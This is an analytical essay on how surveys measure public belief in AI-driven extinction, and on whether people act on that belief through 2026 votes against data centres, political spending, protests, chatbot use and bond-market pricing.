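Estimates of extinction risk change greatly with the form of the answer, as they should if people are making them up. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median was 5%. It then asked people from the same sample to answer in odds, with examples such as the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*,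 one of the institute's employees wrote, in a personal capacity, that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the tournament's experts would have been less affected by it, because most of them already had views on the subject.

Neither the 5% figure nor the 1 in 15 million figure is very reliable. People who type a percentage seldom enter a number between 0 and 1, and people who have just read a list of odds may feel encouraged to choose very long ones.

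Even identical questions can produce very different numbers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that Spencer Greenberg, who ran several such surveys in 2017, got median estimates of 1% and 0.00001% for the chance of human extinction within 50 years from two samples of over 200 people who read the same wording. An intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran the paper's own study in July 2018, asking 395 Americans to type in percentages and then rate their confidence. The median confidence in the 50-year estimate was 80 out of 100, but 49 people remarked, unprompted, that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. They could still have been sincere about their confidence, since it is easy to feel sure that extinction is very unlikely without having considered whether that means 1% or one in a million.

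Changing a single term seems to matter much less. The 2018 respondents gave similar estimates whether they read that humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out". *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2018 survey in which people gave much the same answers about "AI" as about "robots" when asked which products used the technology.

### Medians, means and zeros

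A few people who expect doom can raise an average a lot. If nine people put the chance at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 10%. Answers about extinction by AI were skewed in this way in the June 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities. The mean was 26%, but half the public would have given 15% or less, the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% said there was no chance. "Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction by AI" would therefore be a fair report of the mean, but it would describe most Americans poorly.

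| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, July 2018 | 395 Americans | Extinction within 50 years | 1% | 8% |
| Same survey | Same people | Extinction within 100 years | 5% | 16% |
| Same survey | Same people | Extinction within 500 years | 20% | 29% |
| Coleman and colleagues, July 2022 | 185 Americans | Extinction within 100 years | 5% | 20% |
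| Coleman and colleagues, February 2023 | 143 people in China | Extinction this century | 15% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 Americans | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| Coleman and colleagues, March 2024 | 251 Americans | Extinction within 100 years | 5% | 15% |

People give higher estimates, and fewer answer zero, when asked about a longer period. In the 2018 study, 34% of people saw no chance of extinction within 50 years, 20% saw none within 100 and 7% saw none within 500. The median estimates don't fit together well, because they imply a risk of 1% in the first 50 years, about 4% in the next 50 and about 2% in each half-century after that. A group's medians need not follow the pattern of any one person's beliefs, but it seems more likely that people chose a small, a medium and a large number than that they expect the danger to peak late this century.

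Taken literally, the table also implies that Americans think AI alone is three times as likely to end humanity as all causes combined, including AI. The samples differ, and only Rethink Priorities adjusted its figures to match the population, but naming a danger probably makes it seem more likely. In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues gave examples of causes, including nuclear war and AI. The median estimate for extinction this century was 12% in the group that had received no training, compared with 5% in the two American samples in the table.

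People may also have different events in mind when they think of the end of the world. Billet, who studies beliefs about it, said in comments quoted by LatestLY that some people mean human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that can lead to a utopia.

### How likely would be likely enough

Even a 5% chance of extinction looks like an emergency to anyone who reasons by expected value, multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance that all of them will die counts as 400 million deaths. Most people don't reason this way about extinction. The median American in the 2022 study said the chance would have to reach 30% this century before prevention became the very highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%. People with thresholds that high can sincerely believe in a 5% risk and still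 rank it low.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In January 2023 they asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely a disaster that killed a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. They then asked everyone the same question about extinction. The comparison was meant to show how much worse extinction would be, and the median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%. All participants then weighed extinction against health care, education, law and order, transport and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). Those who had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the others 0.54, a difference that chance could easily explain.

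In March 2023 the researchers studied another 568 Americans and gave some of them a 10-to-15-minute course in expected value. The course did not move priorities either, which averaged −0.69 among those who took it and −0.68 among those who did not. It did lower their median estimate of the risk, from 12% to 5%. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, and that people may not base them on their beliefs about probability.

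But the two control groups, which received neither the city question nor the course, make me-too consistency look doubtful. The January group leaned towards preventing extinction and the March group leaned against it. They differed by 1.2 points, about twelve times the effect of the city question. Everyone in January had just imagined a risk that would kill the whole world's population, while people in March had begun by estimating how unlikely that was. The preceding question may have mattered more than the course, but this is only a guess because the two samples were recruited separately.

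### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Thresholds may be high partly because most people don't think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most (83% of the British sample and 88% of the American one) ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% to 100%.

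Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths should say that the step to 80% is worse, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the step to 100%, because survivors of the smaller disaster can rebuild. Only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American sample chose the step to 100%, so few participants drew the line between existential risks and other disasters where researchers draw it.

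Participants' answers depended on how the question was put. After a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences, 50% of the British and 39% of the Americans thought extinction uniquely bad. When the researchers described a very long and happy future for the survivors, the shares rose to 77% and 67%. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims and neglect what would have come later. Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 thought extinction uniquely bad without any reminder, which suggests that this judgement is related to how people choose their causes.

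Someone who ignores future generations still has plenty of reason to fear extinction, given the 400 million expected deaths among people alive today. The finding helps explain why the public doesn't share researchers' sense of urgency, but not why it puts extinction below homelessness. Not all Americans gave extinction such low priority. In the 2019 paper's first study, 183 Americans on average rated preventing extinction as more important to fund than areas such as education and health care, at 5.4 on a scale where 4 was neutral.

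### How much of the gap is left

Most of the headline gap comes from comparing a broad question about worry with a narrow one about priorities. The 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and the 6% who put AI in their top two issues for *The Argument* are 56 points apart. If we replace the 62% with the 27% who told *The Argument* that extinction was likely, the gap narrows by 35 points. It also shrinks when people can rate any number of issues as important. In the autumn of 2026, 38% were very concerned about AI as a threat to human survival in Quinnipiac's poll, and 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote in Pew's. Those figures leave no gap, although they come from different people and the Pew voters may have been thinking of their jobs.

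*The Argument*'s survey is harder to explain away, because the same voters answered both questions and 25 of every 27 who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues. If half of the 27% who expected extinction were being agreeable or made up an answer, about 13.5% of voters would have meant it. Even if everyone who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly was among them, some 85% of them, or about one voter in nine, would still have ranked other issues higher. Measurement error alone could explain the whole gap only if more than nine in ten of the people who called extinction likely did not mean it.

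That seems too many. In the April 2023 survey, people who thought extinction by AI more likely within 50 years also worried more and were more likely to support a pause, and random answers would not show that pattern. But the link with priorities is weak. In the 2018 study, the correlation between people's estimates of the risk and the priority they wanted the government to give it was about 0.18, so the estimates accounted for only about 3% of the variation in priorities. High thresholds don't explain much here either, because a voter who calls extinction likely presumably puts it above 30%, the level at which the median American in 2022 said prevention should come first.

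Surveys are poor evidence of what such people do. Dreksler and colleagues report that only 7% of the questions in 189 studies of public opinion on AI, from 2014 to 2023, were about behaviour. ORI's *The End of the World*, an American project that began in May 2025, plans national surveys on how beliefs about extinction relate to what people intend to do, but these would still measure stated intentions rather than actions.

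The believers may also think that acting is somebody else's job. In 2022, 92.4% of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction. In 2024, people rated who could make a meaningful difference on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave governments 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical individual citizens 3.0. A person with those views has some reason to vote for a candidate who promises to control AI, but much less reason to act on her own.

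## Votes, ballot measures and local fights in 2026

Voting was one easy way to act on AI in 2026, even for people who think governments can control it and ordinary citizens can't. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC News's exit poll for the midterms of 3 November, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters in dozens of towns also restricted or banned data centres. So the public does act on AI, though it is much harder to tell whether many of these voters were acting on a fear of extinction.

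### What voters told the exit pollsters

Exit polls now include interviews from before election day. According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), CNN's poll combines tens of thousands of interviews from the weeks before the election with interviews at polling places on the day. CBS News also interviewed people in both ways. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that the research firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. NBC, CNN and CBS may well have used the same interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Sampling error is small in samples this large, but pollsters later adjust their figures to match the official count, so early numbers can change slightly.

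The wording of the question is a bigger problem. *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in the Free Press Journal, gives the subject as "AI and data centers", so the answers don't separate the two. Voters could also call several issues crucial at once. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. A separate CBS News (2026) report on its exit poll says that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, more than twice NBC's 23% for AI.

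The answers also varied little from state to state. According to Cato, 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Ohio had more data-centre measures on its ballots than any other state, and a Senate candidate there talked about data centres constantly. Mississippi had no such measures. If local campaigns had produced the answers, Ohio should have been well ahead of Mississippi, but it led by only 2 points. Many voters were probably reporting a national mood, or agreeing that something they had heard a lot about was important.

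Opposition to a data centre nearby was clearer. In NBC's poll 76% said they would oppose one in their community, and CBS found majorities opposed in cities, suburbs and rural areas. In September Quinnipiac found 72% opposed, including 55% of Republicans, 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a Pew finding that 58% of adults disliked politicians who supported building data centres near their homes or communities.

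CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though the party's leader was the country's most prominent defender of data centres. Party loyalty therefore produces a gap between people's views and their votes even on an issue that is local and easy to picture. A similar gap on extinction from AI needn't have anything to do with extinction being remote or hard to believe in.

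### Bans, moratoriums and a recall

When voters could decide on data centres separately from parties and candidates, they almost always chose restriction. They did so in 40 of the 41 local measures counted in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before large industrial projects could go ahead, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

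Other counts are higher, though they don't change the result. Engadget reports 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) cites the Ohio Capital Journal's figure of 47, with 44 decided against data centres and two still undecided. Part of the difference may come from towns that voted on several questions, such as Wilmington, Ohio, which voted on four zoning changes.

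The other states were California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey and Wisconsin. The title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is an overstatement, since many of the measures were moratoriums (temporary halts), zoning rules, limits on energy use or advisory votes. But some were severe, such as a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse.

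Ohio's results are the best documented. WVXU, in *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and other outlets published vote shares, which were unofficial at the time.

| Ohio community | What voters decided | Vote against data centres | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Approved restrictions | 87% | WVXU |
| Trenton | Banned data centres over 25 megawatts | 80% | WVXU |
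| Wilmington | Rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres | About 80% on each | WOWO |
| Sunbury | Banned large data centres | 79% | WVXU |
| Hubbard | Banned all data centres | 77% | Engadget |
| Upper Sandusky | Banned all data centres | Nearly 77% | WOWO |
| Urbana | Banned all data centres | 76% | Engadget |
| Piqua | Banned all data centres | About two-thirds | WOWO |

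These shares are larger than a statewide poll would predict. FOX 2 Detroit reports that 55% of Ohio adults in an October poll by Ohio Northern University opposed data centres in their communities. Measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, often because a developer has named a site, so voters in the towns in the table are probably angrier than those elsewhere. Most Americans had no data-centre measure to vote on.

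Each voter gave up little by opposing a data centre. Someone already in the booth spent a few extra seconds, but also gave up some local tax revenue. WVXU reports that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation put investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. Many opponents presumably knew what their town stood to lose, since CBS's earlier polling found that more people thought data centres good for local tax revenue than bad. The loss to any one voter is small, though, because it is spread over a whole town.

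Barry Blankenship began leading a resistance group in Trenton, Ohio, after developers proposed two data centre projects near his home. In Piqua, voters removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. Ohio's local governments had already imposed 125 moratoriums before the election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Few political issues get that many councils to act within a couple of years. Projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead despite the votes.

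### Why people opposed data centres

Higher electricity bills were the most common reason. Isabel Nissley, who covers the environment for WVXU, said that people in several Ohio communities were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to cut next. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the Ohio Northern poll, found worry about bills and the power grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Other residents told Nissley about noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret.

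Data centres raised two different concerns about jobs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for voters' fear of "being replaced by AI". The Free Press Journal reports that critics say the buildings create too few jobs to justify the tax breaks. This second objection isn't about the technology, and someone who holds it might welcome a data centre that employed two thousand people.

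Many of the accounts describe distrust of technology companies. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that voters saw builders collecting tax breaks while everyone else's bills went up, and that they concluded the companies had "worked the system". Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, complained about farmland, tax incentives and how little say residents had, but says she doesn't oppose AI in general.

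Researchers who warn about losing control of AI mean that humans might be unable to correct or switch off a powerful system. But in Ohio the phrase that mattered was "local control", a town's power to refuse a building. A voter could care passionately about that without ever having thought about rogue AI.

Ballots do not record why people voted as they did, so all this evidence about motives comes from interviews given to reporters, campaigners' accounts and pollsters' comments. The people giving it had reasons to stress some motives over others. Steinhauser campaigns on AI and links data centres to it, whereas Huffman needed the votes of people who use ChatGPT at work.

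CBS found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Either view could influence the other, since a family with a rising power bill may come to dislike AI because of the bill. The two views don't always go together, though. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to harm society more than help it. Since 76% opposed a local data centre, at least 9% of voters opposed one without expecting net harm from AI. The true number is probably higher, because Cato's figures for net harm in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi are only 55% to 58%.

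Harm to society covers far more than extinction, which does not appear in any of the exit-poll results these outlets reported. Other polls give a rough upper limit on the role of extinction fears in opposition to data centres. Even if all of the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in October's ABC poll opposed a local data centre, another 43% of voters, more than half of all opponents, would have opposed one without seeing that risk. The lower limit is zero, since the people who fear extinction may all oppose data centres for other reasons, such as noise.

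Researchers could narrow this down with a survey experiment that describes the same building to everyone, with the same power use, water use and noise, but tells half the respondents that it would train AI and half that it would store bank records. Any difference in opposition would be due to AI itself, and a follow-up question could separate fear for jobs from fear of extinction.

### Candidates and AI money

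Two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates) fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Brad Carson co-founded, wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic. It is not the British polling firm of the same name.

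According to NDTV Profit, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled, against 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI, so most of its wins aren't evidence of what voters think. It did badly in harder races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Darline Graham lost South Carolina's Senate seat despite that spending, and that Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state laws on AI.

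The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost it to Micah Lasher. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. If money had decided the race, Bores should have won. His defeat is only weak evidence that primary voters rejected AI regulation, because they were choosing a representative, and Lasher didn't have to oppose regulation to beat him. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

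The AI industry pulled back after the primaries. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the figures behind that report, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million a week before the vote. One innocent explanation is a belief that money buys more in a primary, when voters know less about the candidates. But a group with that much left to spend might also have feared that its support would harm a candidate.

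Some Republicans seem to have come to the same conclusion about data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called it a pause "in name only". Abbott probably changed his position because he thought voters cared about the issue, though he may have misjudged them.

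### Whether AI decided any races

Some observers thought AI had decided the election. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy and reported that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were "boosters". But Republicans in Congress leaned towards boosting data centres on average, so the figure can't show that boosters did worse unless it is compared with the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats.

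Climate Power, an advocacy group, commissioned an exit poll from Hart Research in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). A party can have an advantage on an issue without gaining votes from it, if the people who prefer its position would have voted for it anyway.

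Cato argues that AI was on many voters' minds but did not define the election. It cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. This is consistent with the 56% in the exit polls, because most voters can consider an issue a major factor even if almost none consider it the most important. Cato favours light regulation, so it has an interest in playing the issue down, but it did not conduct the polls it cites.

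Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) takes the other side, but reports that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats less to attack. Campaigns also choose themes to suit the race, so Democrats in difficult states may have focused on data centres to reach Republican voters. Those candidates would have done worse than Democrats in safe seats whatever they advertised.

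The general swing to the Democrats is the main reason to doubt that AI had much effect on the election. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026) reports that, compared with 2024, the margin moved towards Democratic House candidates by 13 points among women and 16 among men, so the country as a whole must have moved by about 14 or 15. CBS called the election a referendum on Trump, and most voters told its pollsters that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision.

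Sherrod Brown built his Ohio Senate campaign around calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers", so Ohio is the obvious place to look for an effect beyond the national swing. Trump carried the state by about 11 points in 2024, and Brown won by about 5, a swing of roughly 16 points. That is only a point or two more than the national swing, and Brown may have gained from being a well-known former senator. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the swing against Graham must have been larger than 18. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline", but they also portrayed Graham as Trump's puppet, so nobody can say which message worked.

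A small effect can still decide a close race. Brown's margin would have disappeared if about 2.5% of voters had switched to Husted, since each switch narrows the gap by two votes. Nationally, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial. If the same was true in Ohio, and about one in nine of those voters would otherwise have backed Husted, the issue decided the race. That is quite possible, but an exit poll can't establish it because it records how people voted, not how they would have voted in an election without data centres.

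### Protests and petitions against advanced AI

Opponents of advanced AI itself have turned out in much smaller numbers. If the crowds in San Francisco (about 150) and Paris (about 100) were typical of the twenty or so Stop The AI Race rallies on 14 November, 2,000 to 3,000 people took part worldwide.

Petitions have done better, because signing one takes a minute. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Its statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, gathered more than 100,000. Although the signers came from many countries, even the larger number is far smaller than the tens of millions of American voters who call extinction likely.

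Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures to put a ban on data centres over 25 megawatts into the state constitution in 2027. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which came to about 413,000 after the 2022 election. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that record turnout in November has made the task harder. The group may fail, but nobody campaigning against superintelligence has tried to collect nearly as many signatures in one state.

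The comparison is unfair to the protesters in one respect. A resident of Piqua could help pass a binding ban on data centres in her own city by ticking a box on a ballot she already had. No ballot anywhere offered a vote on superintelligence, and a treaty between the United States and China would need both governments to agree. The two groups therefore differed in how much they could achieve, as well as in how worried they were. It would be fairer to compare their organisers, who all have to give up evenings and weekends, but nobody seems to have counted them.

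## What people do with their own tools, money and careers

People can stop using a chatbot, stop paying into a pension or look for another job at any time, while a resident who wants to stop a data centre has to wait for a vote. Private behaviour could therefore show whether people act on their worry about AI, but it is hard to interpret because even someone who sincerely expects a disaster often has sensible reasons to go on using AI and saving for old age.

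### Using AI while worrying about it

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February, up from 34% in 2025, although Pew reworded the question between the two surveys.

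The people who use AI and the people who worry about it could be different people. If worry kept people away from AI, the groups that use it most should worry least. The table shows the shares who use AI and who worry about it, by group, among the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed on 17–23 February 2026.

| Group | Use a chatbot | Expect AI to affect society negatively | Expect AI to affect them negatively |
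|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 24% |

People with high incomes use chatbots most and worry least about AI, but young adults use them just as much and worry most. Among under-30s, the share who use chatbots and the share who expect AI to harm society add up to 114%, so at least 14% must do both. They make up at least a fifth of the under-30s who use chatbots.

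Surveys that compare individuals also give mixed results. Heavy users of AI were less gloomy than non-users in the Annenberg survey, but Pew found that 42% of workers who used AI worried that it would leave them fewer job opportunities, against 30% of those who didn't use it. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed the findings with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Workers who use AI may worry more because many of them have office jobs, which give them more reason to fear it, or because they have seen how much of their own work it can do.

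The largest international study also found that many people use AI regularly while being wary of it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these people, 66% used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it, so at least 20% must have done both. Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use* reports that 50% of Australians used AI regularly and 78% were concerned about negative outcomes. The minimum overlap in Australia was therefore higher, at 28%, which is more than half of the regular users.

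Gillespie and colleagues explain this by saying that people trust AI to give useful help but doubt that it is safe, secure or good for society. Half of the employees in the study also felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, so some of the use was reluctant.

Many worried people also think the harm will fall on somebody else. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (2026). They found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it so for themselves. At least half of those who saw a high risk to society therefore saw a lower one for themselves, which gives them little personal reason to stop using AI. This difference also suggests that most of them weren't thinking of extinction, which would kill them too.

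Most people who avoid chatbots are uninterested in them rather than boycotting them. In a Pew survey, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited concerns about privacy or accuracy. But Pew asked about only five reasons, none of which concerned AI's effect on society, so respondents couldn't say that they stayed away on principle.

A worried person can use a chatbot without contradiction, like the Utah teacher who makes assignments with AI. If that person cancelled their subscription, the developer would lose a few dollars a month and keep training its next model. Avoiding AI entirely would be hard even for someone determined to do it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. Yam contrasted this with the early internet, which people chose to use.

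### The privacy paradox

Long before chatbots, researchers noticed a similar mismatch, which they call the privacy paradox. Many people say they value their privacy but give away personal data for very little. For *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Norberg, Horne and Horne asked people what information they would disclose, then had a market researcher ask them for it weeks later. They disclosed considerably more than they had said they would. For *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker offered students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students more likely to share the addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

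The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that there is no paradox, because people's behaviour reflects decisions about risk in particular situations, while surveys ask how much they value privacy in general. Giving a shop an email address doesn't show that someone would be happy for the police to read her messages. Solove also thinks one person can't hope to manage her data across thousands of companies, so people who stop trying may be acting reasonably.

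Behaviour is also an unreliable measure of what people value. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that didn't, and let them swap. About half of those who began with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who began with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. The second group's choices alone would suggest that hardly anyone cares about privacy.

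These objections apply to AI with more force. Withholding data protects at least some of a person's privacy, but giving up chatbots makes no one safer from rogue AI. Critics who hesitate to call people hypocrites for trading their data for a pizza have even less reason to call them hypocrites for using a chatbot. The old pattern does appear when the worry about AI is about privacy. About seven in ten adults told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure and 49% used chatbots, so nearly a fifth of adults, at minimum, must have both held this view and used chatbots.

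### What interest rates might reveal

People who expect AI to transform or end the world should also save less, and economists have looked for signs of this in the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to be dead. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

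The simplest version of the argument uses a formula called the Ramsey rule, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out in an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the three economists' benchmark for a successful AI transformation, gives 31%.

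Extinction risk affects the interest rate through ρ. The voter imagined earlier, who sees a 51% chance of extinction within fifty years, implies a risk of about 1.4% a year. If everybody agreed with her, ρ would rise from 1% to 2.4%, and the interest rate from 3% to about 4.4%. Chow and colleagues give the more extreme example of someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If they borrow $10 at no interest, they expect to repay only $5, so they should keep borrowing unless the rate is at least 100%.

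They then put published forecasts into a fuller model, with a 2% to 4% chance each year that transformative AI arrives and a 15% chance that it causes extinction if it does. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI never arrived. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years. That rate dates from a month after ChatGPT's launch, so it is a poor guide to what investors think now.

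When the three economists raised the chance that AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100%, the interest rate they predicted rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Even a high rate would therefore not have shown that investors were afraid, because rates would be nearly as high if investors expected AI to go extremely well.

In a later paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields moved around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. The pattern held when they left out any one, two or three releases and when they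 controlled for other economic news, although some results were no longer statistically significant.

Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of explosive growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average fall in yields after a release could mean either that expected consumption growth fell by 0.049 percentage points a year, or that the yearly chance of extinction or of such abundance that money stops mattering fell by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the model multiplies growth by σ, which is set at 2. It would be strange for news of faster AI progress to reassure investors about extinction, so economists have looked for other explanations.

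One explanation for falling bond yields is that AI enriches people who own shares and leaves people who buy safe bonds expecting less. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model of this kind by economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero. Another explanation, from Howard Kung and his co-authors, is that AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around open ones, which anybody can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data can't settle which explanation is right. Their results are decent evidence that investors take AI seriously, but they don't show that investors fear it.

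### Why markets may not reveal the belief

Critics have attacked several steps of the original argument. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves discuss a related difficulty. AI might create new goods so attractive that people would still want more money however rich they became, and so would have no reason to save less. This weakens the link between interest rates and growth, but not the one between interest rates and extinction risk, because after extinction no one would be alive to enjoy the new goods.

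Investors who are unsure how much they will be able to consume may also save more as a precaution. The formula then becomes r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V, where V is the variance of growth. A technology that might make people rich or put them out of work could therefore push rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model, which assumes that the wealthy would control most of the automated labour. Households then compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. So Maresca has built two reasonable models in which rates move in opposite directions.

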